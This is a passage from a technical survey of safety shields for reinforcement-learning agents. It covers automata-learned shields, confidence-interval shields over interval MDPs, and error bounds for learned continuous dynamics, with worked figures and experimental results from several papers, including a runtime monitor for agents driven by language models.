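| Taxi | Safe episodes | 57% | 67% | 100% |
| Taxi | Average reward | −147.61 | −139.62 | −92.93 |
| Grid with second robot | Safe episodes | 80% | 85% | 73% |
| Grid with second robot | Average reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Robot on a pavement | Safe episodes | 93% | 89% | 89% |
| Robot on a pavement | Average reward | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

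Waga and colleagues think the shield did worst on the grid and the pavement because it merged too many states there and blocked useful as well as harmful exploration.

### Merging when outcomes are random

In a random environment, one contradictory outcome is weak evidence. If a drone flies north twice from the same cell and hits a wall only once, the wind may be the cause. The learning algorithm therefore has to compare how often each outcome occurs.

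In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger and colleagues used IOAlergia, an algorithm that learns an MDP from traces. It also starts with a prefix tree, but it records how many traces pass through each branch. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) gives three conditions for merging two nodes: they must have the same label, each action must lead to each next observation about equally often from both, and the nodes that follow them must pass the same test, and so on down the tree. When no more merges are possible, the algorithm divides the counts by their totals to get the transition probabilities.

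"About equally frequent" has an exact meaning, which comes from the older Alergia algorithm. Suppose the agent took an action n₁ times at the first node and n₂ times at the second, and a certain outcome followed f₁ and f₂ times. The frequencies count as compatible if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

The number α sets how strict the test is. A smaller α widens the bound, so more nodes merge. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016) notes that the parameter of such a test effectively controls how far the algorithm generalises.

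Suppose, for illustration, that flying north led to a crash 0 times in 20 at one node and 10 times in 20 at another, and that α is 0.05. The square root is about 1.36 and the bracket about 0.45, so the bound is about 0.61. The crash frequencies differ by 0.5, which is less than the bound, so the algorithm merges a situation in which the drone never crashed with one in which it crashed half the time. The merged state has 10 crashes in 40, a risk of 0.25. A shield with a threshold of 0.3 would permit flying north in both situations, and one with a threshold of 0.05 would block it in both.

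With 200 visits to each node, the bound falls to about 0.19, so the same difference of 0.5 keeps the nodes separate. With only seven visits to each, the bound is above 1, so even a node where the drone always crashed would pass this comparison with one where it never did. Separating a risk of 5 per cent from no risk takes far more data. The algorithm needs about 3,000 visits to each node, and about 150 of the visits to the riskier node would end in a crash.

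*FlexFringe* (2022), a paper on a tool for learning automata, describes another weakness of the test. One merge can force others further down the tree, but Alergia tests each pair of states separately. This can prevent merges and leave the automaton larger than necessary. An alternative, the likelihood-ratio test, covers all of these merges at once.

### Training on slippery grids

The agents in the experiments of Tappler and colleagues had to cross grids with pits and slippery tiles, on which a move could go in the wrong direction. They gained 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 100 for falling into a pit and 0.5 for every step. The training ran in a loop:

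1. The first shield permits every action, and the agent trains for 1,000 episodes.
2. A program reduces the traces to actions and safety-relevant labels, and IOAlergia learns an MDP from all traces so far.
3. Tempest, the tool behind TempestPy, computes a new shield from this MDP. It blocks an action if the chance of avoiding pits for two steps is less than 95 per cent of the best chance available.
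4. The agent trains for another 1,000 episodes under the new shield, and the loop returns to the second step, for 30 rounds in total.

In the model used during training, untried actions leave the state unchanged, which keeps exploration possible. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues propose assuming instead that every untried action causes a violation. This is much safer, but it doesn't cover outcomes of tried actions that have not happened yet. If a drone has flown north 20 times, with a 5 per cent chance of a gust each time, there is a 36 per cent chance that it has never met a gust, in which case the learned model would not include gusts.

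Tappler and colleagues tested three grid layouts at eight sizes each, repeating each experiment 30 times with and without a shield. The shield helped most on large grids and made almost no difference on the smallest. In one layout it made hardly any difference at any size, probably because the pits were further from the best route. On the largest grid of the "walls" layout, all 30 shielded agents consistently reached the goal after about 18,000 episodes, while the unshielded agents still did not all do so after 30,000.

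The paper shows the number of safety violations only in graphs, where it falls at about the same time as the rewards rise. In a medium-sized "zigzag" grid, this happened after about 7,000 episodes with a shield and about twice as many without one. Before that, the average score was close to −100, so even the shielded agents fell into a pit in nearly every episode. In the largest zigzag grid, the number of violations still varied widely between shielded agents at the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suggest that some of the learned models had missed something relevant to safety.

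### No accidents, no evidence

Both shields have to begin by permitting everything, because a trace without an accident fits a harmless environment just as well as one in which the next untried action is fatal. Tappler and colleagues write that an agent must experience some safety violations to learn what is unsafe, so their method can't enforce absolute safety. Merging reduces the number of accidents needed, because the algorithm can use one burnt-out heater to predict the same result after many other histories, but it still needs at least one accident.

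Recorded traces aren't always enough to learn a useful shield. Suppose a company has 10,000 hours of flawless driving. If the learning algorithm treats unrecorded actions as safe, the automaton contains no violations and the shield blocks nothing. If it treats them as violations, the shield blocks everything the drivers never did, including much that is harmless. The recordings provide no evidence for choosing between these shields.

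The accidents can happen in a simulator instead, as they did in all of these experiments. But the shield then inherits the simulator's errors. An engineer who can reset the simulator to chosen states could also compute a model from it directly. The shield can also learn from a milder event that tends to precede the accident. For the racing car, Waga and colleagues counted how often the car left the road and spun indefinitely, but their shield learned to prevent it from staying off the road for several steps. This works only if an expert knows of such a warning sign, and some accidents have none.

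### Known outcomes, unknown probabilities

An expert can also list the possible outcomes of each action in advance and use the data only to estimate their probabilities. The model then includes accidents even if none has happened yet. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues used this approach for traffic lights in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020). Their shield could overrule the lights' existing controller. The shield's model tracked the number of cars waiting on each of four roads and the controller's latest command.

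The program keeps a weight for each possible next state and estimates the state's probability as its weight divided by the total. In the paper's example, the current state has 162 possible successors, each with a weight of 1. After each observation, the program multiplies all the weights by a discount factor, here 0.9, and adds 1 to the weight of the state that occurred. That state then has a weight of 1.9 and the others 0.9, so its estimated probability rises from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent. Discounting reduces the influence of old observations, which lets the model follow changes in traffic.

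The number of waiting cars has no upper limit, so the shield's model counts them only up to a cut-off, initially three per road. If longer queues appear, the program raises the cut-off. It computes a new shield every 500 seconds of simulated time, which is easy because a model with a cut-off of 10 takes 0.2 seconds to solve.

In one simulation, Pranger and colleagues shielded six junctions in Helsinki and blocked a section of the highway, which sent traffic through side streets. The existing controller suited normal traffic but let long queues build up after the change. Adding the shields cut total waiting time by orders of magnitude. This shows that a model can adapt quickly enough to be useful, but it provides little evidence about safety, because the shields were meant to balance queues and the experiments measured waiting time, not accidents.

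Discounting could be dangerous in a safety shield. The traffic experiments used a factor of 0.3, so each visit discarded 70 per cent of the accumulated evidence. The estimated probability of an outcome is then at least 70 per cent right after it happens, but falls to about 0.2 per cent after five more visits without it (illustrative arithmetic, ignoring the starting weights). A shield would soon underestimate the probability of an accident that happens on one visit in six. Brorholt and colleagues also assume that the possible transitions are known, but they can put confidence intervals around the probabilities, so that a shield can be more cautious when it has little data.

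### Traces from language-model agents

Language models now control agents that use software or carry out household tasks, and nobody can write down in advance how such an agent will behave. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a model from the agent's traces. An expert writes a few statements that can be true or false, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for too long". Each combination of true and false values is a state, and the program counts how often each state follows another. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 times, which gives a probability of 17 per cent.

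This method does no merging, so it can't discover hidden states like the heater's warmth. If the expert's statements leave out something that affects what happens next, the probabilities mix different situations. The model also describes the agent and its surroundings together as a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices, so it can estimate the chance that the agent will stay safe but can't identify the safest action. ProbGuard is therefore a monitor rather than a shield in the strict sense. When the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold, it stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

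Wang and colleagues assign a probability to transitions that have never happened, instead of classing them as "safe" or "unsafe". They add 1 to the count of every transition that the expert has not ruled out. If the agent has left a state 30 times and four next states are possible, one that it has never moved to gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3 per cent.

In simulated household tasks, with an agent based on the small language model GPT-4o-mini and 30 traces per task, the results were:

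| Response | Safety threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most accidents, but it also kept the agent from finishing most of its tasks. Issuing a warning instead preserved four-fifths of the completed tasks and prevented about two-thirds of the unsafe runs.

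The same method monitored Apollo, a self-driving system, in simulation. It gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in separate safe runs, but in one of the two collision scenarios the warning came only 0.34 seconds before the crash. At 0.5, that warning came 1.76 seconds before the crash, but the false alarm rate rose to 75 per cent.

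Wang and colleagues also calculated how many traces they would need for a PAC guarantee, which means that the learned probabilities are probably close to the true ones. The household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 traces each to estimate the chance of staying safe to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. With 30 traces each, the results are purely experimental, and even the full number would not protect against badly chosen statements.

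Thirty traces were useful partly because this agent failed so often. At a failure rate of 41 per cent, they contain about 12 unsafe runs on average. If an agent failed in only 1 per cent of runs, 30 traces would have a 74 per cent chance of containing no failures. The traces also record the behaviour of only one agent, so using a new language model would require new traces.

### The expert's remaining work

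With automata learning, an expert doesn't have to write the transitions, but the method needs data and computing time. In Waga and colleagues' work, the shield added at most about two and a half hours to an agent's training. The expert still has to choose the labels, which contain much of the safety knowledge. Tappler and colleagues labelled each tile with its terrain and the directions of any adjacent pits. Because the labels already showed where the pits were, the algorithm only had to learn what happens when an agent moves near one. A real robot would need a sensor to detect the pits.

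For the racing car, the labels described whether the car was on the road, on the grass or outside the arena, and whether the road ahead was straight or curved. A program assigned them from the colours of certain pixels. Wang and colleagues needed about 200 lines of Python to define the states for the household tasks and 250 for driving. Both are longer than the 20-line drone model, although most of the code probably reads the simulator's data rather than describing how the environment behaves.

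Labels that are too detailed spread the data thinly, because the traces must include enough visits to each combination of values. For a simulated car, Waga and colleagues divided the arena into 64 squares and the heading into eight directions, and recorded whether the car had just hit a wall, which already allows 1,024 combinations. Labels that are too coarse hide differences that the algorithm then has to reconstruct from the history. On the smallest grids of Tappler and colleagues, this made the learned models slightly larger than the grids. The shield was useful where the learned model was smaller than the environment.

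Experts can also restrict the merging directly. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), which describes an update to the software library that Tappler and colleagues used, gives the example of a car alarm. Whether the car is locked depends on whether someone has operated the lock an odd or even number of times, and whether the door is open depends in the same way on how often someone has opened or closed it. The user can turn this into a rule that forbids merging a locked state with an unlocked one, however similar they look in the data. With this one fact about cars, the algorithm no longer has to learn the difference from a large number of traces.

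## Learned transition probabilities with confidence intervals

An expert can often list an environment's states without knowing the probabilities of moving between them. A program can estimate these probabilities by counting observed transitions, but a shield computed as if the estimates were exact can be unsafe, because an action that went well ten times may have done so by luck. A more cautious method puts an interval around each probability and computes the shield for the worst values within the intervals.

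Three papers from 2026 apply this method to different sources of data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample from a simulator they can query in any state. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed set of recordings. Brorholt and colleagues collect the data while the agent trains. All three take the states as given, whereas Tappler and colleagues learned them from traces by merging.

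### From counts to intervals

Suppose a drone has flown north from a certain cell 1,000 times, and a gust has pushed it sideways 50 times. The observed frequency is 5 per cent, but the true probability may be somewhat higher or lower. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper end is the probability at which a count of 50 or fewer would have a chance of only τ/2, and its lower end is the probability at which a count of 50 or more would have that chance. For an outcome that occurred k times in N samples, the ends are

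lower = Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, N − k + 1)
upper = Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, N − k),

where Beta⁻¹(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a share q of its mass. The lower end is 0 if k = 0, and the upper end is 1 if k = N. The interval misses the true probability with a chance of at most τ.

The shield requires all the intervals to be right. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, so the designer divides the permitted error by the number of transitions. A model with 100 states and 4 actions has up to 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 transitions. For 95 per cent confidence in the whole model, the permitted error per transition, τ, is therefore 0.05/40,000, or about one in a million.

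Dividing τ by 40,000 makes the interval for the gust only about two and a half times as wide. With τ = 0.05, the interval runs from 3.7 to 6.5 per cent; with τ = 0.05/40,000, it runs from about 2.3 to 9.1 per cent. These figures are illustrative, as are the other worked figures in this section unless a paper is named.

The result is a PAC guarantee, which involves two probabilities. A shield might limit the chance of a crash to 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This means the drone's risk of crashing is at most 1 per cent if the intervals are right, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the samples were misleading and the limit may not hold.

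The guarantee also holds only if the samples are independent, the probabilities stay the same, and each state includes everything that affects what happens next. If all 1,000 recorded flights took place on calm mornings, the interval applies only to calm mornings. Unlike the traffic-light shield in the previous section, these intervals give old observations the same weight as new ones.

### The worst case within the intervals

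A robust MDP has a set of possible probability distributions for each state and action. An interval MDP is a robust MDP in which separate lower and upper bounds on the probability of each next state define this set. The shield treats the uncertainty as an adversary that can pick any distribution from the set.

The risk calculation resembles the one for m(s, h) in the first section, with an extra maximum for the adversary. Write β(s) for the worst-case probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s when the agent acts as safely as possible. It is 1 if s is unsafe. Otherwise

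β(s) = min over actions a of max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · β(s′),

where P(s, a) is the set of distributions that fit the intervals. Applying the right-hand side to all states is one robust Bellman step, and a program repeats it until the values settle.

To find the maximum for one action, the program first gives every next state its lower bound. It then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous next state until that state reaches its upper bound, then to the second most dangerous, and so on. For a drone flying north beside a building, this might give:

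| Next state | Interval | Risk from there on | Worst-case probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free cell | 0.85–0.95 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Cell beside the wall | 0.04–0.12 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Crash | 0.01–0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The worst-case risk is 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.07. If the observed frequencies were 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, using them directly would give a risk of 0.044. With a threshold of 0.05, a shield that used the observed frequencies would permit the move, while one that used the worst case would block it.

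Galesloot, Brorholt and their colleagues compare each action's risk with a fixed threshold and ignore the risks the agent has already taken, so small risks can add up. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevent this with a violation budget. The budget starts at the total permitted probability of harm, and the agent must divide it among the possible next states before knowing which one it will reach. The worst-case average of the new budgets must not exceed the old budget.

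In the chain of four decisions from the first section, action B leads to harm with probability 0.1, and the total limit is also 0.1. If the agent takes B once, the harmful outcome uses 0.1 × 1 of the budget, which leaves 0 for the other outcome. The shield then blocks B for the rest of the run. The budget also solves the problem of the two rooms, where a shield in the left room had no information about what the agent would have done in the right one. With a budget, the agent has to commit in advance to an amount for each room, for example 1 in the left and 0 in the right.

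Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows their shield is safe for all probabilities within the intervals. They also prove that, under some conditions on the abstraction, a policy that follows the shield can earn almost as much reward as the best policy that is safe in this sense.

### Outcomes that never happened

If an outcome never appears in N samples, the lower bound on its probability is 0 and the upper bound simplifies to 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N). The table below gives the bounds for the model with 100 states and 4 actions. The last column shows the cumulative risk over 100 steps if every step carried the same risk.

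| Samples per state and action | Upper bound for an outcome never seen | Accumulated over 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 13% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 76% |
| 20,000 | 0.07% | 7% |

The bound approaches zero but never reaches it, because an outcome with a small enough probability may not appear in any finite number of samples. Without further knowledge, the shield has to allow for the possibility that any action in any state leads directly to a crash, even flying north in an empty field. If the model has five separate crash states, the adversary can assign this probability to each of them, so merging them into one lowers the total. Even with the merged state, 20,000 samples per state and action would be too few to guarantee a crash probability of at most 5 per cent over 100 steps.

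One remedy is for an expert to supply the transition graph. If the graph lists a crash only for cells next to a building, the program can set the probability of a crash in the open field to exactly zero without any samples. Galesloot and colleagues and Brorholt and colleagues both assume such a graph, and Brorholt and colleagues call this much more realistic than assuming the exact probabilities are known. Supplying the graph still takes most of the work of writing a model by hand. If the expert forgets an outcome, the program fixes its interval at zero, however cautious the intervals for the other outcomes are.

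Listing too many outcomes is usually harmless, because the upper bounds on their probabilities shrink as data accumulate. The exception is again a rule that requires the agent to reach a target. Galesloot and colleagues use such a rule and give every listed transition a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, so in the model an agent that waits long enough is certain to escape a dead end through an exit that exists only in the graph.

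The other remedy is to assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If no real transition has a probability below 5 per cent, and the lower bounds of the observed outcomes add up to more than 95 per cent, no other outcome is possible. If an action has always led to the same next state, ruling out other outcomes takes 279 samples with the τ used above. It takes 1,422 samples if the minimum is 1 per cent, and 14,279 if it is 0.1 per cent. An action with two equally likely outcomes needs about 9,400 samples for a minimum of 5 per cent, because each of the two lower bounds is below the true value.

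The minimum transition probability is easy to find in a game whose programmer set the chance of slipping to 10 per cent. For a real drone, setting a minimum means assuming how likely the rarest possible event is. If a motor fails once in 100,000 steps, a minimum of 1 per cent is too high, and the program would treat motor failures as impossible when its data contained none.

### Sampling from a simulator

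With a simulator that can start from any state, the designer can give every state and action the same number of samples, including the dangerous ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this in two versions each of three environments:

| Environment | States in the shield's model | Rule | Permitted chance of violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Media streaming | 1,040 | Use the fast setting at most 50 times in 100 steps | 50% |
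| Media streaming with a danger level | 2,222 | Keep the danger level at 20 or below | 50% |
| Grid with bombs | 225 | Never enter a bomb cell | 50% |
| Grid with bombs and medics | 4,950 | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay there | 1% |
| Pac-Man | 4,624 | Avoid the ghost | 5% |
| Slippery Pac-Man | 4,624 | Avoid the ghost | 50% |

In Pac-Man, the shield's model keeps the positions and directions of the player and the ghost but drops the coins, which affect only the reward. Dropping them makes the model much smaller, because the coins can be in up to 2²⁸ configurations for each arrangement of player and ghost.

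They compared four shields. The first used the true probabilities and the method for known dynamics from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025). The second used the same method but treated the observed frequencies as exact. The other two used confidence intervals, one with a known transition graph and one with a known minimum probability. The three learned shields had from 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair, and the intervals had an overall confidence of 95 per cent.

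The shield built on observed frequencies often failed to keep its agents within the safety limit when it had a small or moderate number of samples, although the agents frequently earned high rewards, for example in Pac-Man. A risky action that happens to cause no accident in its few samples gets an estimated risk of zero. Such errors don't average out, because the shield permits actions whose risk it underestimates and blocks those whose risk it overestimates, so the agent mostly encounters underestimated risks.

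Both interval shields stayed within the limits, and with more samples their rewards approached those of the shield that used the true probabilities. With little data they were too cautious, and sometimes no shield existed. In slippery Pac-Man with few samples, no policy met the requirement under the worst case within the intervals, even though the rule allowed the ghost to catch the player in half of all episodes. The shield without a known graph also needed a minimum number of samples from every state and action before it could rule out unseen transitions.

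The safety measurements are rough because each covers only 45 evaluation episodes, 15 from each of three training runs. In 45 episodes, a shield with a true failure rate of 5 per cent would fail about twice and one with a rate of 10 per cent four or five times, which is too small a difference to tell them apart reliably. The experiments are good evidence that shields based on point estimates can fail badly, but the main support for the interval shields is the proof, which covers only the simulator.

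### Learning from a fixed dataset

A hospital or a chemical plant may have years of records but no way to try anything new. In this setting, called offline reinforcement learning, the number of samples for each action depends on how often the people or program in charge chose it.

The 10,000 hours of flawless driving in the previous section gave no reason to prefer one shield over another, but they become useful if an expert lists a crash as a possible outcome of each manoeuvre. A manoeuvre that appears 10,000 times without a crash then has a crash probability of at most 0.14 per cent, with the τ used above. For manoeuvres the drivers never tried, the intervals still run from almost 0 to 1, so the shield blocks those manoeuvres wherever the graph lists a dangerous outcome.

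Galesloot and colleagues use a simpler interval based on Hoeffding's inequality. It extends the same distance on both sides of the estimate, namely

η = √(ln(2/τ) / (2N)).

They say they chose this interval for its simplicity and that tighter ones may be possible. The difference is large for rare events. With 1,000 samples and the τ used above, η is 8.5 percentage points, while the Clopper-Pearson bound for an unseen outcome is 1.4 per cent. Reducing η to 1.4 points would take about 35,000 samples.

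Galesloot and colleagues combined the shield with two existing algorithms for improving on a baseline policy, the one that produced the data. One of these algorithms, SPIBB, follows the baseline wherever data are scarce, which is safe only if the baseline is safe. The researchers therefore shielded the baseline too, removing its unsafe actions and dividing the probability of those actions equally among the permitted ones.

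The experiments covered four tasks: randomly generated MDPs with 50 states, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a maze with two randomly moving ghosts and about 118,000 states. Each experiment ran 1,000 times, with an overall confidence of 90 per cent. The results give the average performance and the average of the worst ten runs for each dataset size.

The shield helped most when there was little data. In the maze, even the worst ten runs with the shield did better than the average run without it, at every dataset size. In these tasks, a negative reward indicates that a policy risks entering an unsafe state, and on the frozen lake, shielded policies almost never had one. With the smallest datasets, they stayed out of the holes but never reached the goal. With large datasets, shielded and unshielded policies performed about equally well.

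The formal guarantee may explain little of these gains. The theorem assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. Where none does, the shield permits the actions closest to the threshold, and the guarantee does not apply. The random MDPs have 800 transitions, with four actions per state and four possible outcomes per action. After 100 visits to an action, η is still about 22 percentage points, more than the permitted risk of 20 per cent. In the runs with little data, many states probably had no action that met the threshold, so the shield permitted the closest ones without the guarantee.

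In some tasks, the shielded baseline did worse as the dataset grew. The threshold stayed the same while the intervals shrank, so more actions had a worst-case risk below it, and some of these were risky. With little data, the wide intervals had provided an extra safety margin. A designer who wants to keep risk below 5 per cent should therefore set the threshold to 5 per cent, rather than set a higher one and rely on wide intervals to compensate.

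### Learning during training

Brorholt and colleagues cannot reset their agent to a chosen state. They start with a transition graph and no data. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes while a program counts the transitions. The program then computes new confidence intervals and a new shield, and the cycle repeats.

A shield needs a rule for actions with wide intervals. Suppose the probability that an action leads to an unsafe state lies between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield blocks the action because it uses the upper bound, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound and permits it.

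A robust shield can prevent its own improvement. If it blocks an action because the interval is wide, the agent never tries it, and the interval stays wide even if the action is harmless. An optimistic shield lets the agent collect the missing data, but it can only block an action after accidents have raised the lower bound, so it learns about danger much as an unshielded agent does.

Brorholt and colleagues use the robust version by default, but in 5 per cent of its steps the agent picks a random action and the shield does not interfere. In two of their five environments, restricting these random steps to permitted actions kept the agent from finding better routes. But an episode of 100 steps contains about five unshielded ones, so no guarantee covers training.

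Each configuration was run 100 times. In most environments, the agent committed about as many safety violations during training with the adaptive shield as with a shield computed from the true probabilities, while the unshielded agent was generally less safe. Before the first update, the robust shields classified almost every action as too risky and mostly fell back on the least risky ones, whereas the optimistic shields classified almost every action as safe.

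The robust reading did not always produce the safer policy. In one environment, an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random. The agent first found a mediocre route and flew it often, which narrowed the intervals along it. Other routes looked worse because their intervals were still wide, so the robust shield kept the agent on the first one. The optimistic shield let it try other routes, some of which were safer. With the robust shield at its default settings, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes, above the 5 per cent threshold.

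More frequent updates made this kind of problem worse in some environments and better in others. The table gives the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy, with its average reward in brackets:

| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | 12.9% (14.94) | 8.3% (14.89) | 7.0% (14.72) |
| Ant avoiding a predator | 9.7% (−10.74) | 4.5% (5.27) | 4.0% (6.06) |
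| Grid with sinkholes | 5.4% (78.71) | 3.6% (57.05) | 3.6% (57.93) |
| Choice between two roads | 0.0% (5.12) | 0.0% (5.12) | 0.0% (5.12) |
| Checkpoints near a gravity well | 0.0% (−2.32) | 3.9% (8.27) | 8.2% (12.92) |

An early update probably does harm when it commits the agent to a route that looks safe only because the agent has taken it most often. Near the gravity well, early updates produced a shield so strict that the agent lost reward on average.

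The horizon mattered too. In the environment with two roads, one is safe and the other gives a higher reward but is dangerous. When the shield looked up to 75 steps ahead, the agent took the dangerous road and came to harm in 40.1 per cent of episodes. When it looked 100 steps ahead or more, the agent took the safe one.

Most of these results come from intervals without a PAC guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues also tried Hoeffding intervals, but the robust shields based on them sometimes remained too imprecise to be useful. The default intervals start wide and shrink as samples accumulate, with the initial guess counting as 5 to 10 observations. If such an interval starts at 0 to 100 per cent and an outcome then occurs 500 times in 1,000 samples, the interval shrinks to between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent. Chance alone typically moves a frequency like this by 1.6 percentage points, so an interval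 this narrow would contain the true probability only about a quarter of the time. An error of that size is often harmless, but nobody can state a confidence level for the resulting shield.

They also tested point estimates and got the opposite result to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. In the ant's environment, the agent almost never left the area around its starting point. Their estimator adds nine imaginary observations of every listed outcome, so an untried action with one fatal and one harmless outcome has an estimated risk of 50 per cent. After 20 harmless attempts, the estimate is still 24 per cent. Point estimates can therefore be too high or too low, depending on what the program assumes before it has data.

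### The cost in samples

The 15-by-15 grid with bombs has 225 states and 5 actions, so taking 20,000 samples of each action in each state requires 22.5 million simulated moves. A simulator can produce these quickly, but a robot making one move per second would need 260 days, plus the time to carry it back to each starting position.

The total grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. Going from 100 states to 200 doubles the number of state-action pairs, while the stricter τ adds only about 10 per cent to the samples each pair needs. Larger reductions are possible when an expert knows that some probabilities are the same. If the wind is equally strong in all 100 cells of a grid, the program can pool the counts, and 10 flights in each cell provide as much information as 1,000 flights in one. But if one street is windier than the rest, the pooled interval will be narrow but wrong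 for that street.

The expert also has to define the states, mark the unsafe ones, and supply either the graph or the minimum probability. The remaining steps need little new software, since the model checkers PRISM and Storm can already calculate worst-case risks for interval MDPs. This approach requires a finite list of states, so continuous positions and speeds must be divided into cells or handled with a different kind of learned model.

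## Learned continuous dynamics with error bounds

A program can learn how a machine moves without dividing its positions and speeds into cells. It uses regression to fit a function to recorded movements, and this function predicts the next state from the current state and action. The prediction is never exact, so the shield must allow for the error. The largest possible error is hard to determine because the program can measure errors only in the states that were recorded.

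### Predicting a region

Suppose a robot stands at 2.00 m and the fitted function predicts that its next action will take it to 2.30 m. If the function is never wrong by more than 0.01 m, the robot will end up between 2.29 and 2.31 m. To look another step ahead, the shield applies the function to every position in that interval and widens the result by 0.01 m again. This produces a reachable set, as for a vehicle with known equations, and the shield blocks the action if the set touches an obstacle. (The worked figures in this section are illustrative arithmetic unless a paper is named.)

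*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) starts from the safety rule and works backwards. Its learned model is linear:

next state = A · state + B · action + c + Δ,

where each element of the error Δ lies between −ε and ε. The method puts this formula into the rule in place of the next state and gives Δ its most harmful value. That leaves a condition on the current state and action. For example, take a car with a speed limit of 10 m/s that chooses an acceleration a every 0.1 seconds, and suppose the model's error is at most 0.05 m/s. At 9.8 m/s, the condition is 9.8 + 0.1a + 0.05 ≤ 10, so the car may accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s².

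### Where the error bound comes from

A Gaussian process is a regression method that returns two numbers for each state x, a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The standard deviation is small near recorded data and grows with distance from them. How fast it grows depends on the kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two states should be related. If f is the true function, the bound has the form

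|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x).

The bound holds for all states at once if the norm of f, which measures its size and roughness relative to the kernel, is at most some number B. β equals B if the measurements are exact, but noise makes β larger, and the bound then holds only with a chosen probability.

Suppose a drone has measured the vertical push of the air only once, at an altitude of 1.5 m. The kernel has a standard deviation of 1 m/s² and a length scale of 0.5 m, and B is 2. The bound is 0.2 m/s² five centimetres from the measurement, where σ is 0.10 m/s². It rises to 1.6 m/s² half a metre away and almost 2 m/s² a metre away. A shield with this bound is cautious wherever the drone has not flown, without anyone having to mark those places.

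But someone has to choose B and the kernel. A sharp downdraught that begins at 1.4 m would have a much larger norm than a gentle breeze, and one measurement at 1.5 m cannot reveal it. It would not show up in σ either, because for a fixed kernel σ depends only on where the drone took its measurements, not on the values it measured.

A Lipschitz bound needs a simpler assumption, that the model's error changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between states. This amount is called the Lipschitz constant. If the error is 0.002 m at a recorded state and changes by at most 0.2 m per metre, then 4 cm away it is at most 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.01 m. The constant is hard to get from data, because the steepest change between two recorded states is only a lower estimate and the error may change faster somewhere in between. The bound also needs recordings close to every state the machine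 might visit. For a drone with six state variables, ten evenly spaced values of each make a million states.

Conformal prediction assumes nothing about smoothness. The engineer sets aside some recorded movements, say 199, and measures the model's error on each. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, the next error will be no larger than the 190th smallest of these. This bound holds for any model, though it is wide for a bad one. The method requires the old and new movements to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely.

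A shield violates this condition because it changes how the agent behaves. If the 199 movements come from a car driving along the middle of a road, they include little hard braking. With the shield on, the car brakes hard near walls, where the model may be much less accurate, and the 95 per cent figure no longer applies. The engineer can record new movements with the shield on, but the new bound changes the shield, so the car behaves differently again.

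The 95 per cent is also an average over all situations, so a model could make all its large errors beside walls. If the shield looks 20 steps ahead, the engineer can be 95 per cent sure of all 20 steps by allowing each one an error probability of 0.25 per cent, which requires at least 399 held-out movements. The engineer can instead treat each 20-step run as one item and use its largest error, which requires many complete runs.

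### How the error grows

Even a correct bound on one step can become useless over many. Two robots that start 1 cm apart may be 1.1 cm apart a step later, for instance because the one in front is also slightly faster. The old error is then multiplied by an expansion factor g of 1.1 before the new error is added. With a one-step error of ε, the bound after n steps is

ε(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1).

For a one-step error of 0.01 m, this gives:

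| Expansion factor | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.04 m | 0.07 m | 0.09 m | 0.10 m |
| 1.0 | 0.05 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| 1.1 | 0.06 m | 0.16 m | 0.57 m | 4.43 m |
| 1.2 | 0.07 m | 0.26 m | 1.87 m | 73 m |

(With a factor of 1, the formula becomes nε.) These errors limit how far ahead the shield can usefully predict, but they do not build up in the robot's actual movement, because the robot measures its position again after every step. If the robot has half a metre of free space on each side, the prediction is useful for 18 steps with a factor of 1.1 and for 13 with a factor of 1.2.

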